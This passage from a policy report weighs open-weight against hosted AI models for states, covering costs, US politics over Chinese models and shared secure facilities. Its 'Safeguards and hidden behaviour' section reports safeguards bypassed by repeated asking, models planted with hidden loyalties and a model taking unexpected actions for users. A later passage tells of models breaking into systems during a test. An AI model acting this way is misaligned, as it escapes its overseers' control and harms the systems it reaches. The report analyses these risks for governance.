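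| CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of jobs | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |

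Hosted models' lead over downloadable ones in general capability nearly disappeared for a few weeks in the autumn. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on a widely used index when it launched on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 in November. A host's bargaining power therefore rises and falls with each release, and a member that signed up for ten years would be accepting fixed conditions in return for a lead that might nearly disappear for weeks at a time.

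Moonshot may have deliberately widened the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before publishing the model's weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits frank and unusual. Users can train such a skill back in, though this probably takes more work than removing a refusal. If other developers follow Moonshot, open-weight models could match closed ones at office work while staying well behind them at hacking.

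### A free download is not free use

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot stores most of them in about half a byte each. The file fits on a cheap disk, but the accelerators must hold all of it in memory to answer at a useful speed. The chip maker AMD ran the model on eight of its large accelerators, without aiming for top performance. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), instructions for popular software that runs models, gives a configuration with two servers of NVIDIA H200 chips. For efficient service, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast connections between them.

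Suppose a state rents 64 accelerators at $3 an hour each. It would pay about $4,600 a day, however little anyone used them. Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro from its own servers for $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. At those prices, a heavy user who sends three million tokens a day and receives one million would cost $16 a day.

| The state's own installation | Cost per day | Heavy users needed to match Moonshot's price |
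|---|---|---|
| 8 accelerators, no extra staff | About $580 | 36 |
| 64 accelerators, no extra staff | About $4,600 | 288 |
| 64 accelerators and ten engineers at $150,000 a year | About $8,700 | 545 |

A national civil service could easily have 545 heavy users, but one ministry in a small country might not. The ministry might still pay more to run a downloadable model, since its questions would stay in the country and nobody could withdraw the model.

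Open-weight models also spare a state the hardest part of hosting, which is guarding the weights, because anyone can already download them. The state would still have to protect the questions it asks and any version it had trained on secret data, and it would have to limit what the model can do. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a minor problem or an unclear instruction, and advises setting explicit limits. A state that runs the model alone needs engineers who can confine it, because it lacks the developer's monitoring that hosted customers have as a second safeguard.

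States with little money can use smaller, less capable models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or more recently.

Many users of downloadable models pay a company to run them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI handled through its API at the end of March. They also think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

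A ministry that uses Fireworks is a hosted customer again, and Fireworks, an American company, can read the ministry's questions unless the ministry has extra protection. But the ministry has more choice than a customer of Anthropic. Willison (2026) counted seven companies selling Kimi K3 through a single marketplace on the day its weights came out. If one of them refused the ministry or raised its prices, the ministry could get the same model from another, so no single host can make heavy demands.

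The licence restricts hosts more than users. A business that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Governments that use the model internally should not need an agreement, but a shared facility that charged 20 governments for access might need one.

### Washington's campaign against Chinese models

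American politicians see the spread of these models as a threat. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Its main examples of US companies using them are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They use the models for tasks such as customer service, programming and stocktaking. The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

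The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee attribute the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance near the frontier, and concede that the United States has no open-weight rival at that price. They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 and which Congress later had to pay billions to remove. The comparison exaggerates the cost of switching, because a company can often replace a model, unlike a radio mast, by editing a line of software, though it would have to repeat its tests and any fine-tuning.

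Washington debated a ban in the summer but has so far decided against one, according to Mozilla. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on legislation that would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, so a state that must avoid Chinese software has an American alternative about three months behind the Chinese one.

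A ban would also be hard to draft. The blog Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit a plain download, because the law may treat the weights as exempt information. Moonshot's new licence changes this for companies that sell access to Kimi K3, because they now have a contract with a Chinese company. The Commerce Department could block that transaction, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

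Such a measure would affect a foreign ministry that relied on Fireworks or Amazon to run Kimi K3, but it would not disable a copy on the ministry's own machines. The ministry might still be pressed to remove that copy, since the House report also calls for working with allies, and the chips running it are probably American too. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, as a hedge, open-weight models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume.

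### If Chinese developers stop publishing

Nobody has promised to keep publishing weights. Moonshot's first model was closed, and the company switched to open weights after a poor reception. It did so because open weights attracted attention and because it lacked the computing power to serve all its customers itself. Both reasons could fade as it grows. Interconnected notes that Alibaba has already tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. The House report describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that the strategy has reached the stage of charging them.

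The companies' need for revenue is enough to explain most of this, even if there is no master plan. Either way, a state that uses the models faces the same risk, because the Chinese government or a company's board could end the supply of new ones.

The loss would be gradual, unlike the cut-off of June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. If no better open-weight model appeared, it would be about 14 months behind by the following November, but it would still do everything it does today. Only users that need the newest abilities, such as cyber agencies, would have to find another source within months.

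### Safeguards and hidden behaviour

Weak safeguards are another concern with these models. AISI easily bypassed the safeguards of the open-weight models it tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again. A ministry that offers such a model to the public would have to add its own filters.

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which this happened to well-meaning users, and standard tests often missed the change. A health ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own language should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards.

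A model's provenance is harder to check. The House report warns that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. The same is true of American models. In experiments where loyalties were planted in models, testers were best at detecting them when they could check the training data, but Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open-weight releases came with a full account of how its data was put together. A state that fears a hidden bias could ask models from two rival countries the same questions and have staff examine the answers that differ.

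American agencies also allege that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly through distillation. The House report recommends penalizing developers that do this, so a government that relies on the model could be drawn into a dispute over how Moonshot made it.

### Can withholding still work?

Open weights defeat a regime that depends on withholding a capability permanently. By autumn, a downloadable model will probably be able to do whatever closed models can do this spring, and nobody can recall it once it is released. Some of the danger is already here. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Firefox's makers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000.

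A lead of three or four months is also worth little for general office work. Few governments would open their logs to a foreign inspector to get slightly better summaries. A host that wanted many members for such work would have to offer easy terms and a low price.

A six-month lead matters much more in cyber defence. AISI treats it as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Judging by the July results, a defender with Kimi K3 would have missed about 20 complete attacks that a better-equipped enemy could carry out. Defenders therefore have good reason to accept vetting and monitoring in exchange for access to the best closed models, and a host has good reason to require them.

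Open-weight models can serve as the fallback. The Decoder reports that the company Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off OpenAI models that had broken into its systems during a test in July. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining negotiated access to the best models with open-weight models as a hedge and domestic machines to run them.

The evidence favours this division of labour over either extreme, provided that the host drops its restrictions once open-weight models catch up. The host could test each year's open-weight models and lift its restrictions on any capability they match. It would then need a constant supply of new frontier models to keep any control.

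The same reasoning weakens the case for an international emergency reserve that holds a closed model one generation behind the frontier. In December 2026 that model would be Claude Fable 5.1, which the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly equals. The reserve could run a downloaded model instead, without asking any developer for its weights, and spend its money on chips.

### Releasing models in tiers

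Developers could also decide model by model how much to publish. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release based on tested risk. Weights would be published only with credible evidence that the developer can manage the dangers, and riskier models would stay under restricted access. The plan for a European institute sorts models in much the same way.

Moonshot already releases its models in two steps. It offered Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. Until then it could still have changed or withdrawn the model, and the British and American institutes published their first results four days before the weights came out. An interval of three to six months would give defenders time to protect their own systems with the hosted model before attackers could download it. But the developer would lose much of its advantage, because an open-weight model released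 after six months would face much stronger competition.

Licences are a poor substitute for withholding the weights. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

The larger weakness is that one developer can publish what another has judged too dangerous. Developers have no common standard for what to withhold, and the EU's code of practice, which also covers open-weight models, is voluntary. Moonshot's decision to reduce its model's hacking skills shows that a Chinese developer may withhold some capabilities without a treaty, but Moonshot made that choice alone and could reverse it with its next model. Any agreement on tiers would need to include the Chinese developers, because one among only American and European developers would not cover the best open-weight model in the world.

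## Who pays for a shared secure facility, and how is its capacity divided?

A host that charges governments to use a guarded model has to compete with open-weight models that are free to download. Guarding the weights costs nearly the same for one state as for thirty, because the site needs the same shielded building, vetted staff and mock attacks. Chip and electricity costs rise roughly in proportion to use.

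### What top-level protection might cost

Nobody appears to have published a price for SL4 or SL5 protection alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing the gaps in weight security would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, but gives no sum. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States at "tens of billions" of dollars, which seems to cover whole data centres as well as their protection. Nevo proposes first building small pilot sites that only run finished models. These sites are closer to what a shared host needs.

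The only estimate of how much of a budget security would take comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team. The speaker guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said the figure was not well calibrated. At that ratio, an organisation that spends $3 billion a year would spend $1 billion of it on security. A site that only runs models might pay less, because it has less to protect than a company that also trains them. Planning the protection from the start would also save money, since IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that adding security to a finished data centre costs more.

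Computing is easier to price. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt American AI data centre costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, including chips, buildings and power. At that rate, $20 million a year pays for about 2.4 megawatts, enough to run roughly 1,300 recent NVIDIA accelerators. A smaller site would probably cost more per megawatt.

### An example with 1, 10 and 30 members

Suppose, for illustration, that guarding one site costs $1 billion a year and each member uses $20 million of computing a year. If *n* members split the security bill equally, each pays $1 billion ÷ *n* for security plus $20 million for computing.

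| Members | Security, per member | Computing, per member | Total per member | Budget of the facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | $20 million | $1,020 million | $1.02 billion |
| 10 | $100 million | $20 million | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| 30 | $33 million | $20 million | $53 million | $1.6 billion |

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners to join. The first nine save the founder $900 million a year, and the next twenty save each member another $67 million. Doubling the membership from 30 to 60 would save each member only $17 million more.

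Even with 30 members, a state would pay more than two and a half times the cost of its computing. That could be justified for cyber defence but hardly for tasks such as drafting letters.

A bigger membership also makes the site a more attractive target. A spy who broke in could read 30 governments' questions, and a saboteur could cut off all 30 at once. Li and Mueller (2026), in the World Economic Forum article *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, warn that building at scale lowers unit costs but can concentrate cyber risk. Attackers with the $1 billion budgets assumed under SL5 would find it easier to justify spending that much on the secrets of 30 governments than on those of one.

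With 30 members, the facility could afford to respond by spending more on security. Its security bill could triple to $3 billion before each member paid as much as each of ten members does in the table. A second site with its own full security would raise the cost per member from $53 million to about $87 million. The service could then survive the loss of one building, but thieves would have a second copy of the models to target.

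### Who should pay for the guards?

Securing a dangerous model also benefits people who don't use it. Nevo and IAPS argue that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. This is a reason for governments to pay, and Nevo wants the US government to own the American SL5 facilities.

If the host's government has to guard a model anyway, foreign members could join for little more than the price of their computing, which is $20 million each in the example. This would be their cheapest option, but it would weaken their claim to a say in how the site is run. Members that want rights over the facility will probably have to help pay for its guards.

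Splitting the cost equally would exclude most small states. If ten members instead paid in proportion to national income, a country with half their combined income would pay $500 million towards security and a country with 1 per cent would pay $10 million. The large country might then consider building its own site.

EuroHPC, the EU body that runs shared supercomputers, has a budget of around €7 billion for 2021–2027, according to *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024). The EU provides about €3 billion, the participating countries a similar amount and private members €900 million. For AI supercomputers, IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that the EU pays up to half the purchase price and up to half the running costs. The organisation that hosts the machine must cover the rest and can take ownership after five years.

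Through this system, countries as small as Luxembourg and Slovenia have their own machines. A secure host cannot satisfy its members by giving each one a site, because every extra site needs its own guards.

### How EuroHPC divides its computing time

EuroHPC measures time in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one accelerator working for one hour. IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that runs one of the machines, gives the terms for AI projects on its *Get access* page. The last row of the table comes from EuroHPC JU's 2025 call for larger, mainly scientific projects.

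| Route | GPU hours | Time to a decision or access | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Up to 5,000 | 2 working days | Up to 3 months |
| Advanced users | 10,000–50,000 | 4 days | Up to 3 months |
| Demanding projects | More than 50,000 | 10 days | Up to 12 months |
| AI research | 20,000–90,000 | 1 month | Up to 6 months |
| Regular access | Depends on the machine | Up to 4 months after the deadline | 1 year |

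The smaller routes handle requests in the order they arrive, as EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises small firms. For regular access, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals and recommends which should get computing time.

These rules suit temporary projects, but a government service runs indefinitely, and 64 accelerators running day and night would use up 50,000 GPU hours in 33 days. A shared host would therefore have to give each member a lasting share of its capacity and set a rule for dividing the rest.

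### Contribution, need, auction or expert review

Dividing capacity **by contribution** is the simplest rule. The EU's share of time on a EuroHPC machine reflects what the EU paid towards it, and the countries that paid the rest control the remaining time. A state that paid 1 per cent of a secure host's costs would get 1 per cent of the host's capacity, a small share but one it could plan around.

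Dividing capacity by need is fairer but invites exaggeration, since every ministry can describe its work as urgent. EuroHPC reserves access for broad groups, such as start-ups and small firms, rather than judging need case by case. It also sets time aside for chosen projects. In November 2026 its board took a step towards giving Destination Earth, the EU's digital model of the planet, access in 2027 and 2028 (EuroHPC JU). A host for states could judge need by facts that members can't easily inflate, such as population or a confirmed attack on a hospital network.

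**An auction** would give capacity to the highest bidder. EuroHPC doesn't need one because it doesn't charge for time under its access calls. If members bid with ordinary money, a rich state's tax office could outbid a poor state's hospitals. Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has dealt with the same problem since 2005 by giving food banks an invented currency to bid for truckloads of donated food. Those that serve more poor people get more of it. A host could give its members credits in the same way. A ministry could then save credits by running routine work at night and spend them when it needed answers quickly.

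**Expert review** works for science because applicants can describe their research openly. EuroHPC expects users of its AI facilities to help publicise their work and submit a final report (EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*). A cyber agency could hardly tell a foreign committee which of its networks it wanted to check.

| Rule | Effect on a small or poor state | Effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A small but predictable share, or nothing if it cannot pay | The biggest payers have the most capacity, wherever the attack is |
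| Need | Potentially generous, if it can prove its case | Help goes to the right place, but only after someone has checked the claims |
| Auction with money | It loses whenever richer members want the same hours | Prices jump just when it needs help |
| Auction with credits | It can compete if the host gives it enough credits | It can spend its savings, but may run out in a long emergency |
| Expert review | It needs staff who can write strong proposals | Too slow, unless the experts have approved emergency plans in advance |

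Dividing the facility's capacity takes more than one rule. Each member's share could depend mostly on what it contributes, with a guaranteed minimum for even the poorest, and members could bid credits for idle capacity. Expert review would be best reserved for allocating capacity to research.

### When everyone needs the model at once

Pooling helps when members' busy periods come at different times. Suppose each of 30 members owns one share of the capacity and normally uses half of it. If an attack on one member tripled its demand to one and a half shares, the others' idle capacity would cover the excess. Up to 15 members could triple their demand at once without exceeding the facility's capacity. If all 30 did, they would want 45 shares and get two-thirds of that.

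Cyber defence is the use most likely to make every member need capacity at once, because a newly discovered flaw in common software endangers them all on the same day. The host could not meet that demand by renting extra machines from an ordinary cloud company, since the weights must not leave the guarded site.

The members would have to agree in advance on which requests come first when capacity runs short. Requests from hospitals and from agencies under attack could take priority, while translations and summaries waited or moved to downloadable models. Each member would also need a guaranteed minimum share, or a large state could take a small one's capacity when both were under attack. Software should apply these priorities automatically. EuroHPC's fastest ordinary access route takes two working days, and at that speed an agency attacked on a Friday evening might wait until Tuesday.

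A host country could still order the operators to favour it, which is another reason to pay for a second site in a different member state.

### A small developer that cannot guard its own model

A small company might also need a guarded site if it trained an unusually strong model with a new method and had nowhere safe to keep it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that overly strict security rules could create barriers for small firms. A shared facility would let such a company meet a strict rule without building its own secure site. Nevo envisions a similar role for the pilot sites, as "emergency" homes for models found after training to be critical.

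The developer would encrypt the weights and send them to the facility on a disk, since Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted disks for very large transfers between guarded enclaves. Once an attested machine had received the key, the developer would have to erase every other copy, including training backups and any copies left on rented machines. Securing the model at the facility cannot undo an earlier theft, so the best time to move it is before training ends.

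The company could go on improving its model, but only inside the site. Under the draft SL5 standard, engineers must test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave that holds weights, including code for fine-tuning or studying the model. A start-up that changes its software several times a day would find this painful.

Cloud companies already offer parts of such a service. Amazon Bedrock runs models from smaller developers, including Cohere. Microsoft and Google rent out machines with protected accelerators. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how to ship a model as an encrypted package that only an attested machine can open. These services spare a developer the cost of a data centre, but memory attacks have exposed weaknesses in their hardware protection. Gekker and colleagues propose dedicated hardware to guard weights where today's protected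 chips are not secure enough.

The developer would have to trust the custodian with more than the file.

| What the developer hands over | What the custodian could do | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Copy them, or study them to improve a model of its own | A custodian that develops no models, and keys that no single party can use |
| Access to customers | Turn customers away or favour a rival's model | Published admission rules and an outside appeal |
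| Records of use | Report too little use and underpay | Usage counts that an independent auditor checks |
| The power to leave | Refuse to return or erase the weights | An encrypted spare copy whose key trustees hold |

Amazon and Google sell models of their own, so a small developer has reason to prefer a public or independent custodian. But no custodian can protect the developer from the government of the country where the site is located.

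Hosting another developer's model need not be expensive, because the site already has its guards and the added cost is mainly the chips that run the model. The facility could charge the developer, for example, 5 per cent of its sales, or $2.5 million a year for a company that sold $50 million of access. Member states would gain another supplier. The facility should keep each developer's model in a separate enclave with its own keys, because otherwise one break-in could expose all of them.

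### States that cannot contribute

A rich state can share the benefits of AI with a poorer one by giving money, computing power or access to a finished model. Money is the most flexible, and computing power lets the recipient run an open-weight model under its own control. Only access lets the recipient use the best closed models, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the host.

Belfield proposes offering states access in return for accepting safeguards. An International AI Agency would promote research, access and benefit sharing, develop the safeguards, and check that states follow them. Under a companion agreement, only states that complied could import the most advanced chips. A country too poor to buy many of these chips would lose little from the import restriction, so access would have to be its main reason to join.

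EuroHPC lets some users from outside the EU use its supercomputers for free. For the older ones, eligible countries include Armenia, Moldova, Tunisia and Ukraine. For newer ones, a country outside the EU must have joined one of the EU's current research or digital programmes (EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*). A shared facility can therefore admit users from poorer states without charging them, although sharing time on a supercomputer is much less sensitive than sharing a model that can attack networks.

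Under the cost model, subsidised members would be cheap to add because they barely change the security bill. If 20 states pay $70 million each and ten more join for free, using $20 million of computing each, each payer's cost rises to $80 million. If the newcomers are small and use only $2 million each, it rises to $71 million.

As Ho and colleagues warned, access alone would do little for poor countries. Donors would also have to pay for training and local networks, which might well cost more than the computing.

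Donors can also lose interest. If the subsidy depended on an annual vote, a poor state could lose its service after an election in a donor country. The uranium bank in Kazakhstan avoided this risk by collecting enough money at the start to cover about two decades of running costs. A fund of $200 million, paid in advance, would give each of ten small states $2 million of computing a year for ten years.
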